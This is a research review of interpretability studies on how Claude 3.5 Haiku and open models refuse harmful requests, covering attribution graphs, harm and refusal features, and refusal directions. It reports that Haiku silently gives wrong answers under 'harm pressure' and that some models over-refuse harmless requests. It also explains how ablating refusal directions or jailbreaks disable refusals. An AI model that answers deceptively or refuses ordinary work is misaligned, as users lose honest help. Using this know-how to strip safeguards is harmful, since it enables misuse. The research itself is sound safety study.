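# How Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests: specific harm features feeding general "harmful request" features

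## How attribution graphs are built and where they fall short

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that features inside the model that respond to particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests of any kind, which then trigger a refusal. These connections probably formed during fine-tuning. Refusal is one of the main protections against misuse, so knowing which internal signals it depends on would help predict which harmful requests the model will fail to refuse.

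A language model reads text as tokens (words, fragments of words or special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for such models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within each position, using many simple units called neurons. The values of all these parts for a given text are the model's activations. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and a single number measures how far an activation points along it. Some researchers hold that one such direction controls refusal.

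Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text, and the result is called a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further to act as an assistant and to refuse harmful requests.

Outside researchers can no longer test the claim by querying Claude 3.5 Haiku on Anthropic's own platforms. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the model as retired on 19 February 2026, though partner platforms set their own retirement dates. Anthropic has committed to preserving the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, but has not published them or the network its researchers trained to interpret the model.

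### From the model to the graph

The method starts from a belief about neurons. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, and the usual explanation, superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so smears each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers with more readable units. These units are features: each is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept that people can name. The network is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. With x_ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ for the feature activations there and ŷ_ℓ for the imitated MLP output,

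a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

where E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. Training rewards a close match to the real MLP outputs and penalizes feature activity.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, so by that measure the features miss roughly a fifth of what the MLP layers do. The error was lower, 11.5%, for an 18-layer research model. But when Ameisen and colleagues swapped that model's MLP layers for the CLT's features, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of non-trivial prompts.

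To close that gap on a given prompt, the method adds the missing part back as fixed amounts, in error nodes. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly, but only because it was built to, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Error nodes can't be interpreted and have no inputs in the graph, so a chain traced back to one stops there. This happened when the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for an office macro to steal passwords. Almost every node over the scrambled words was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the origin of the refusal-related features.

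The CLT does not replace the attention layers. The method copies the original model's attention pattern, meaning which positions drew on which others and how strongly, and freezes it along with the model's normalization factors. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear and easy to calculate. However, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. In one multiple-choice test, the model correctly answered "B" for 1945 as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but did not show how the model picked out 1945 from the other dates. Later work on attention in the same model addresses this gap.

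Researchers can now compute the edges of the attribution graph, a map for one prompt and one output token of how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. The calculation extends one from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activity of the source on this prompt and w is the rise in the target's input for each unit of that activity, summed over all direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

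In an invented example, a harmful-request feature has a threshold of 1. A toxic-chemicals feature, active at 4 with a weight of 0.5, contributes 2.0. A feature for instructions from a user, active at 2 with a weight of 0.3, contributes 0.6, and a feature for fiction contributes −0.4. The total is above the threshold, so the harmful-request feature fires at 2.2. Without the instruction feature, the total is 1.6 and the harmful-request feature still fires. Without the chemicals feature, the total is only 0.2, so it doesn't fire. Because of the threshold, removing a source can reduce a feature's activity by more than the value of the source's edge. Here, removing the chemicals feature, whose edge is 2.0, lowers the harmful-request feature's activity from 2.2 to 0.

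The graph omits silent features. This is a serious limitation when studying why a model failed to refuse, since the reason may be that something suppressed a relevant feature. Researchers can add a silent feature if they already suspect it matters. They can also look for candidates by comparing paired prompts, as Ameisen and colleagues did with questions about known and unknown people, and selecting features active on at least one prompt of a pair.

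A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node to sum to 1, and add up the strength of every path from a node to the output. If M is the matrix of scaled edges, the sum M + M² + M³ + … equals (I − M)⁻¹ − I, which can be computed with one matrix inversion. They then remove the nodes with little total influence. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20% of the explained behavior. They describe the cut-offs as arbitrary.

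Hundreds of nodes may still remain, and researchers merge related ones by hand into supernodes. They need to do this because features with similar roles can differ between prompts. Twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" had no active features in common, although each plainly required something like a "say 'during'" feature. But merging by hand relies on human judgment, and labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled features even in two-digit addition, where they could afterwards check every possible input, and expected labeling to go worse with "dozens of gradations of refusal features." They thought a label such as "harmful request" probably lumps together features with specialized roles at different depths.

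An attribution graph describes the corrected stand-in, so its implications for the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by ablating features in the original model, which means removing or suppressing them, and seeing what changes. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, which guards against fitting the interpretation to the results. But part of the test is almost certain to succeed. If a graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word, then suppressing A weakens B almost automatically, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation behind the edge between them. Only the changes in C and in the word's probability are informative. Researchers also often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changes, and they typically try several layers and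 keep the one with the largest effect. The best evidence is therefore a change in what the model writes, as in the tests on its refusal to advertise cleaning with bleach and ammonia.

### Connections across many prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, which is not enough to show that many kinds of harm feed a general harmful-request feature. For that, Lindsey and colleagues used global weights, which estimate how strongly features influence each other across many prompts. These estimates start from the virtual weight V between two features, which measures the overlap between what the source adds to the residual stream and what the target reads from it. V alone is a poor guide to influence because millions of features share the residual stream, and two that never fire together can have a large V by accident.

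Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA. For a source i and a target j,

TWERA = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where E is an average over a large sample of text. A pair that never fires together scores zero, however large its virtual weight.

The TWERA correction introduces its own distortions. Many feature pairs with tiny virtual weights have high TWERA scores, so co-activation can dominate the ranking. A poisons feature and a harmful-request feature could score highly largely because they are active in the same text. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably turns off another, the two are never active together and their score is zero, so a search by TWERA would tend to miss features that inhibit refusal on harmless requests. The score also excludes any influence that attention carries from a dangerous word to a later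 token.

### How closely the graphs track the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the graphs match the model in two of their checks. In graphs for 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph implied. The Spearman correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly), but they do not say which model they used. On the 18-layer model, they disturbed the original and its corrected stand-in in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the errors compounded over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. A refusal chain from a word in the prompt to the first token of the answer may cross many layers, and the method's predictions are least accurate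 over such distances. Neither number is reported as a measurement of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the account of its refusals relies on the individual ablations in that model.

The published cases are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their findings as proof that a mechanism exists in particular cases, without guaranteeing that it operates elsewhere. Several other groups have since rebuilt the method on small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2, using their own transcoders. In a joint review with researchers from those groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. Because the replications used different models, they support the method more than they support any one result on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

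The CLT itself may also hide steps in the model's computation. In 2026 researchers showed that this can happen in a toy network whose weights they had set by hand. The network takes four inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Its first layer computes the XORs and its second layer combines them. A CLT trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features fired. Four first-layer features each matched one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and added the answer directly to the second layer's output. The CLT had thus replaced a two-step computation with a sum of one-step lookups. Separate transcoders for each layer preserved the second step.

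The training penalty encourages this shortcut. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty, which grows with √N for one feature with N equal outputs but is about proportional to N for N separate features. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders did not show this imbalance. This evidence is indirect because nobody has the true circuit of a real language model to compare with.

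In a claimed chain from specific harms through harmful-request features to refusal, such an error would tend to link the dangerous words directly to the refusal and omit the stage in between. Lindsey and colleagues found an intermediate stage anyway, so this flaw is unlikely to have produced it. The chain may still be incomplete, since a direct link in the graph may stand for several steps in the model. The lookup features in the toy case also corresponded to no neuron in the network, so a CLT can add units that the model lacks even while it omits steps.

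### Whether neurons needed replacing

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes the premise that neurons are too mixed to study and argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

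Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John," a connection that is hard to see from what makes it fire alone. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

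A circuit can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

None of these results concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku or contradicts the refusal chain, but they weaken the reason for studying the model through a CLT. They also suggest a good check: tracing the same refusals through the model's own neurons, which would avoid the CLT's reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues note that the rest of their procedure also works with neurons, although CLT features scored much better on their measures of interpretability. Only Anthropic has the weights needed to do this,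 and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the company's interpretability team has turned from fully decomposing models towards work with a nearer-term use in safety.

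## Anthropic's account of refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues make their most detailed case with a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Mixing the two produces toxic chloramine gas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses the request, though it readily writes an advertisement for either product alone. Neither word is enough to trigger the refusal by itself, so a list of forbidden words could not produce this behavior. The model has to use the fact that mixing the two is dangerous, which makes the prompt useful for looking for a step between the words and the refusal.

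### From cleaning products to "I"

Anthropic fine-tuned the model to begin its refusals with "I apologize," so Lindsey and colleagues used the first "I" as a proxy for the decision to refuse and traced the graph back from it.

The chain begins with features for words in the prompt, such as "clean," "bleach" and "ammonia." These activate specific harm features for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia, or related household products such as vinegar. The specific harm features activate harmful-request features, which activate features for situations in which an assistant should refuse. These in turn activate features that promote the word "I" at the start of a refusal. The boundaries between the last three groups are fuzzy. The refusal also depends on features that respond to the format of the conversation, in which a human makes a request and an assistant answers.

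The danger features also support warning the user, which would be a reasonable response to this request. The graph includes a group of features that are active when an assistant warns a user, but the assistant features and the refusal features both inhibit this group. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training made refusal such a strong default that it displaces the warning.

### Suppressing parts of the chain

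To test the graph, Anthropic's researchers suppressed three groups of features in the original model, one group at a time, and recorded each reply. They set the temperature to 0 so that the model always produced its most probable next token.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the danger features, the refusal and warning features both weakened, and the model complied with the request but eventually added a warning. The suppression did not cover the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the model's own reply, so the model could detect the danger again after writing them.

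Suppressing the harmful-request features also prevented an immediate refusal, but this time the reply read more like a public safety announcement than an advertisement. This is the strongest evidence for the account, because the model still represented the mixture as dangerous, but without the harmful-request features this no longer led to a refusal. On this prompt at least, recognizing a danger and treating a request as harmful are separate steps.

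Suppressing the features for the conversation format also removed the refusal, and the model began its response with a warning. This is expected from the graph, because the assistant and refusal features had inhibited the warning features.

The three replies together are stronger evidence than any one alone, because they differ in the way the graph implies. The model complied when it lost the danger features and gave safety advice when it kept them. If the interventions had merely damaged its ability to refuse, there would be no reason for the replies to differ in this way.

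However, Lindsey and colleagues set the features to minus two or minus three times their normal activity, not to zero as the word "ablation" suggests. This cancels what a feature contributes and then adds the opposite, so the first test may have pushed the model toward treating the mixture as safe. The test shows that the danger features can control the refusal, but not that setting them to zero would have removed it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such large factors are necessary because interventions capture a feature's role incompletely. If so, other parts of the model may also carry the danger signal that leads to the refusal.

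The features were grouped by hand, and the line between harmful-request features and refusal features is fuzzy, so some features in the harmful-request group may belong further along the chain. Suppressing that group would then block the refusal more directly than the diagram shows. The line between danger features and harmful-request features is firmer, since suppressing each group led to different replies.

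The graph also explains only the word "I", which is a good marker of refusal in this model, and not the reasons the model gives afterwards. Each test had only one reply, so there is no estimate of how often the model would still refuse under the same intervention. The example also does not show that every refusal of a harmful request has these stages. For the scrambled request, error nodes hid whatever came before the refusal features.

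The model also declines questions when it does not know the answer. Features for the conversation format activate "can't answer" features by default, and features for familiar names or known answers suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and says it can't find a record of anyone by that name. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features, it named a seemingly random sport instead. According to the graph, activating the unknown-name features on the same question about Michael Jordan, the basketball player, should have made the model decline, but it did not. They describe such failures as uncommon in their case studies, but this one is a reason not to rely on a graph of a refusal without an intervention to back it.

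### From one danger to many

Lindsey and colleagues examined whether other dangers lead to refusal by the same route. They started from a general harmful-request feature and used global weights to find the features that tend to activate it. Many of these represented particular kinds of harm, and the published examples are features for assassination, criminals and blackmail. They were not specific to conversations with an assistant. The researchers also followed the global weights in the other direction and found refusal features deeper in the model.

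They then built attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, and ranked features by their average influence on the output. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. These features were also strongly connected to each other in the global weights. The two analyses therefore support each other, though both depend on the same cross-layer transcoder.

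Lindsey and colleagues use this evidence to distinguish two classes of features. Specific harm features, such as one for backdoors in the context of hacking, are active mostly in the kind of text models see in pretraining. They feed harmful-request features, which respond to many kinds of harm but typically only when a human asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate. Partly because of this difference, the researchers think fine-tuning connected the two classes.

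The account is somewhat appealing because it explains how a model could refuse so many different things. Each danger needs only a link to the general harmful-request features, and everything after that can be shared. The account also implies that a harmful request can get through if the model fails to recognize the danger, or if it recognizes the danger but not that the user is asking for help with it. Lindsey and colleagues found the second kind of failure in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

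The small open model Gemma-2-2b-it may also have a similar structure. In a preliminary study, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi made the model refuse harmless requests by adding features for themes such as infectious disease or scams, and the refusals matched the theme.

The evidence from many prompts is still weaker than the evidence from the bleach prompt. For instance, Lindsey and colleagues do not report suppressing the blackmail feature to see whether the model would then help a blackmailer. Across the 200 prompts, they measured influence within the graphs, and the usual influence score ignores the sign of each edge. A feature that works against refusal could therefore rank as highly as one that promotes it. They also report no matching ranking for harmless requests, so some of the several dozen features might be influential in many replies that begin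 with "I," whether or not the model refuses.

The global weights also leave out attention. Harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's turn, so attention must carry information there from the dangerous words earlier in the request. It may keep the specific harm feature active at the later position, in which case the global weights describe the right connection. Lindsey and colleagues did often see the same feature active on many neighboring tokens. But attention could also carry the signal directly to the harmful-request feature, and the global weights would miss that route.

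The influential features also differ in what they add to the residual stream. They fall loosely into several groups by meaning, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier. Such a classifier would separate harmful requests from harmless ones using one weighted sum. Because the grouping is loose, it is modest evidence in the dispute over whether one direction controls refusal.

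### Harm and refusal in attention

In a follow-up on the same model, published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues found that harm and refusal features are involved in attention, which the original graphs leave unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When each question came after a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, an effect they call harm pressure. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

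Random guessing would score about 50%. A model that reliably chose the wrong answer would score close to zero, so the drop alone does not show a consistent strategy of misleading harmful users. It could equally come from something that disrupts how the model selects an answer, and the rest of the study suggests this explanation.

Attention layers consist of several attention heads. For each token position, called the query, a head gives a score to every position it can draw on, called the keys, and takes most of its information from the keys with the highest scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke these scores down into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving out bias and error terms,

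score = Σ a_i b_j (q_iᵀ W k_j)

where a_i is the activity of feature i at the query, b_j is the activity of feature j at the key, q_i and k_j are the directions of those features, and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. A positive term draws attention to the key and a negative term pushes it away.

This showed how the model picked 1945 in the question about the Second World War. Kamath and colleagues found a small set of attention heads in which "correct answer" features on the right option combine with features at the end of the prompt that represent the need to give a multiple-choice answer. This combination makes the heads attend to the right option and carry its letter forward.

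Goel and colleagues used the same approach to work out what goes wrong under harm pressure. The harmful statement mostly did not change which answer the model represented as true. The "correct answer" feature was weaker than before but still favored the correct answer in all but 7% of cases, while the model got roughly half of the questions wrong. The heads no longer attended reliably to the correct answer, so the errors could not be explained by a later layer reversing a correct choice by the heads.

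The interference came from a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect," which is active when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side, this feature interacts with harm-detection features on the key side to lower the attention score. In one of the answer-selecting heads, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refuse-and-redirect feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. So the head attends less to content that the model has flagged as harmful, and that content is often the correct answer.

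To illustrate how this can change the answer, suppose, with invented numbers, that the "correct answer" features give the correct answer a score of 3.0 and the wrong one 1.0. Harm-detection features subtract 3.0 from the correct answer's score and 0.2 from the wrong one's. The totals are 0 and 0.8, so the head attends more to the wrong answer. Suppressing refuse-and-redirect removes both deductions, which returns the scores to 3.0 and 1.0, and the head attends more to the correct answer.

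In the real model, suppressing that one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that attention mediates the effect.

Intervening on harm detection was less successful. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not consistently restore accuracy. Strengthening it on the wrong answer, so that it also looked harmful, raised accuracy to 81%, but Goel and colleagues had to steer at earlier layers and at more of them. One possible reason is that many features contribute to assessing harm. In the invented example, if five features each lowered the correct answer's total by 0.6, suppressing one of them would raise that total only to 0.6, still below the wrong answer's 0.8. Parts of the model's activity that the researchers' features do not capture also interact with refuse-and-redirect,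 in ways the researchers have not fully worked out.

If many features across many layers do feed into refuse-and-redirect, the structure would resemble the chain in the bleach example, where features for specific dangers feed a more general one. In that chain, harm features activate refusal features, which promote the first words of a refusal. In the new result, the two kinds of feature act together under harm pressure to change what the model attends to, and the model gives a wrong answer without openly refusing. A search for refusals that begin with "I" would miss this behavior. The studies used different sets of learned features, so it is unclear whether refuse-and-redirect corresponds to any of the several dozen features from the SORRY-Bench prompts.

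The same mechanism may operate outside multiple-choice questions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined one of the answer-selecting heads on a wide range of text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. More generally, the head seems to find earlier content that the model is about to mention again, though Luger and colleagues do not yet have a description precise enough to test properly. If that is right, refusal features acting on this head could affect what the model retrieves in many kinds of answer. Goel and colleagues found some early signs of this. Refuse-and-redirect also interacts negatively with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, whom the model usually sends to a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user wanted a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a legitimate one.

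Harm pressure did not affect the base model, which answered every question correctly, so the behavior appeared only after further training. Goel and colleagues leave open whether that training created the refuse-and-redirect mechanism or extended one the base model already had.

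## One refusal direction or many features

The several dozen influential features in Claude 3.5 Haiku seem hard to square with the older and simpler view that a single direction controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and compared the average activations:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

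Both averages come from the same layer and the same token position, just after the user's instruction. The refusal direction is r. Removing r means setting the activations' component along it to zero. Adding r to the activations on a harmless prompt shifts them towards those typical of a harmful one.

The 13 models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but when the direction was removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful." Arditi and colleagues conclude that this one direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

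Arditi and colleagues claim that refusal passes through a single direction, but they leave open how the model gets there. In Haiku, the chain from specific harms to a general harm signal could set the value along that direction, so the two accounts conflict only if refusal also depends on signals outside it. There was an early hint of this in Llama 2. Once the direction was removed, the largest Llama 2 model complied with 62.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the content of the prompt fully explains the gap.

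### Cones and categories

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. A direction had to meet two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its replies to harmless ones alone. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

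λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with each λ at least zero and not all of them zero

where the b's are N perpendicular directions. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The cones got worse as they grew, because more of the directions sampled from them had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions.

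Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second one perpendicular to it also weakened in later layers. They therefore looked for directions where removing any one leaves the others' presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several, although the ones they found later tended to be weaker. Removing more of them at once from Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal further, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the original difference-of-means direction.

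These independent directions are the best evidence against a single direction, since directions that affected refusal through one shared axis should fail the stricter test. But an optimizer finds directions that can control refusal, whether or not the model normally uses them. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained every direction towards the same target replies, generated with the difference-of-means direction. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

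Averaging separately over different kinds of refusal also gives different directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed one direction for each of 11 categories. Some categories involved harm, such as hate speech and help with crime, and others involved requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but several were close to perpendicular.

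Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a terse statement of confusion. At the reported strengths, most directions made the models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, so the refusal rates had little room to differ. At lower strengths, Joad and colleagues saw a broadly similar trade-off, though the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests took effect more gradually.

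Removing directions produced larger differences. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals in a pooled test, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1%. The size of this gap is uncertain, because in another test in the same study, removing a direction for safety refusals alone largely ended refusals of that kind. The mixed-direction result still partly supports the single-direction view, since one direction stopped most refusals across very different categories.

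To explain the pattern, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, simpler relatives of the CLT that rewrite the activations at one layer as a sum of a few active features. They found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to particular topics or styles. Some of the core features respond to harmful requests in general, much like the harmful-request features in Haiku. But the labels are rough, since several core features looked related to harm in one dataset and to the model's limitations in another.

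### One number that carries most of the signal

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, asked whether a direction that can control refusal is also one the model normally uses. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified the 3,000 connections that contribute most to the value along the refusal direction at layer 15. They then measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, which are positive when refusal is more likely than not.

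On 64 harmful prompts, the average log-odds was 4.94. Disabling the 3,000 connections lowered it to −9.73, while disabling matched random sets left it between 4.55 and 4.70. With the 3,000 connections still disabled, the researchers then restored a single number at each prompt token, the activation's value along the refusal direction at layer 15. The average log-odds rose to 4.10, which recovered 94.2% of the loss (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%).

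Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that this does not show natural refusal is one-dimensional. They chose the connections for their contribution to this number, so the damage likely affected mainly that number. They also measured the recovery only at the end of the prompt, not in full replies. A direction can also steer a behavior without accounting for most of it. In a different test on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, replacing the value along the steering direction explained less than a third of the natural change in behavior.

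An invented example shows how a single direction can control refusal even though each kind of harm has its own. Suppose there are 100 types of harm. Each adds 2 units along an axis that all types share and 2 units along an axis of its own, and all the axes are perpendicular. The cosine between any two types is then

(2 × 2) / (√8 × √8) = 0.5

which is in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. In the average of all 100 types, the shared part is still 2 units, but each specific part shrinks to 0.02. Together the specific parts have a length of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, so the cosine between the average and the shared axis is

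2 / √(2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.995

Averaging over many types of harm would recover the shared axis almost exactly but hide almost all of the specific parts, even though the specific part is as large as the shared part in every case.

The example also reproduces the results of adding and removing directions, if later layers refuse whenever the value on the shared axis is high enough. Adding the direction for any type of harm raises the shared value by the same amount, so every direction has the same effect on refusal. Removing the blackmail direction from a request about explosives takes away only 1 of the 2 shared units, so the model may still refuse, while removing the average direction takes away both. Similar real harms presumably overlap more than dissimilar ones, but the example shows that a low cosine between categories is no evidence against a common control.

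### How wide the bottleneck is

Lindsey and colleagues compare the refusal chain in Haiku to a funnel, but leave open whether it narrows to one yes-or-no signal or keeps separate signals for different reasons to refuse, such as a politically charged request. This matters for safety because if there is only one signal, a jailbreak that blocks it could disable every refusal.

Many directions can affect refusal by moving the same shared axis, so counting the directions that work does not settle whether refusal is one direction or many features. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looked for the smallest number of dimensions that reliably both causes and suppresses refusal. For refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one dimension was enough and further dimensions added little. Several distinct directions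 worked about equally well, as expected if they move a shared axis.

Even with five dimensions, Wang and colleagues could not reliably control refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining a question about nuclear fission and fusion because an instruction said to decline every request. Part of the contrast with safety refusals may come from the method, because they derived the safety directions from prompts and the general ones from replies. In the Qwen model, removing three or more dimensions also began to make the output incoherent, so failing to control refusals that way is weak evidence of how many dimensions refusal needs.

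*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also supports a narrow bottleneck. In the open model OLMo, swapping more dimensions of moral content between prompts had a growing effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal leveled off after one dimension, which represented harm. By contrast, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along substantially more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. This is weaker evidence of a wide bottleneck, because the harmless requests that a model refuses may cover more topics.

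The bottleneck therefore looks narrow for harmful requests in small open models and wider for refusals in general. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are still hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck. One possible explanation is that the model refuses only when several separate signals add up to a threshold. Removing any one signal could then be enough to prevent the refusal, and so could lowering their total along one direction.

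Lindsey and colleagues consider the loose grouping of the influential features consistent with a cone, but features in different groups could still share a large component, as the types of harm do in the invented example. The width of any such cone in Haiku is unknown. The model's "can't answer" features suggest a separate route for refusals unrelated to harm.

### Whether the direction stands for harm or for refusing

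Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the directions in earlier work may represent harm in general rather than the act of refusing. In Haiku, suppressing the harmful-request features was enough to prevent an immediate refusal, much as removing the refusal direction was in other models. But they add that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than those models, so stopping it from refusing may require intervening earlier in its computation. In that case, the earlier directions could still represent refusal.

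The difference of means cannot distinguish the two readings, because chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones. The two sets of prompts therefore differ in both harmfulness and the model's response. Separating harmfulness from the response requires cases where the model makes a mistake, either answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones that models refused. They compared the activations for these with those for refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones, at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they grouped by whether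 the model refused. The researchers then extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless instruction. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether the instruction could cause harm. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly," while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No." This suggests that the refusal direction mostly promotes refusing without making the instruction seem harmful to the model. However, refusals can also begin with "No," so a direction that represented both harm and refusal might also leave the answer unchanged.

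*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions may vary across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Both results fit a chain in which varied harm signals come before a more uniform refusal signal.

For the open models, the evidence favors the usual interpretation of the refusal direction over the one Lindsey and colleagues suggest, at least at the end of the prompt. It also supports their broader claim that detecting harm and refusing are separate steps. The answer may also depend on the layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned in middle layers and furthest apart in late layers, so a direction taken from the middle layers may mix the two. *Decided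 Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a sharper separation in a multilingual model, where the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer.

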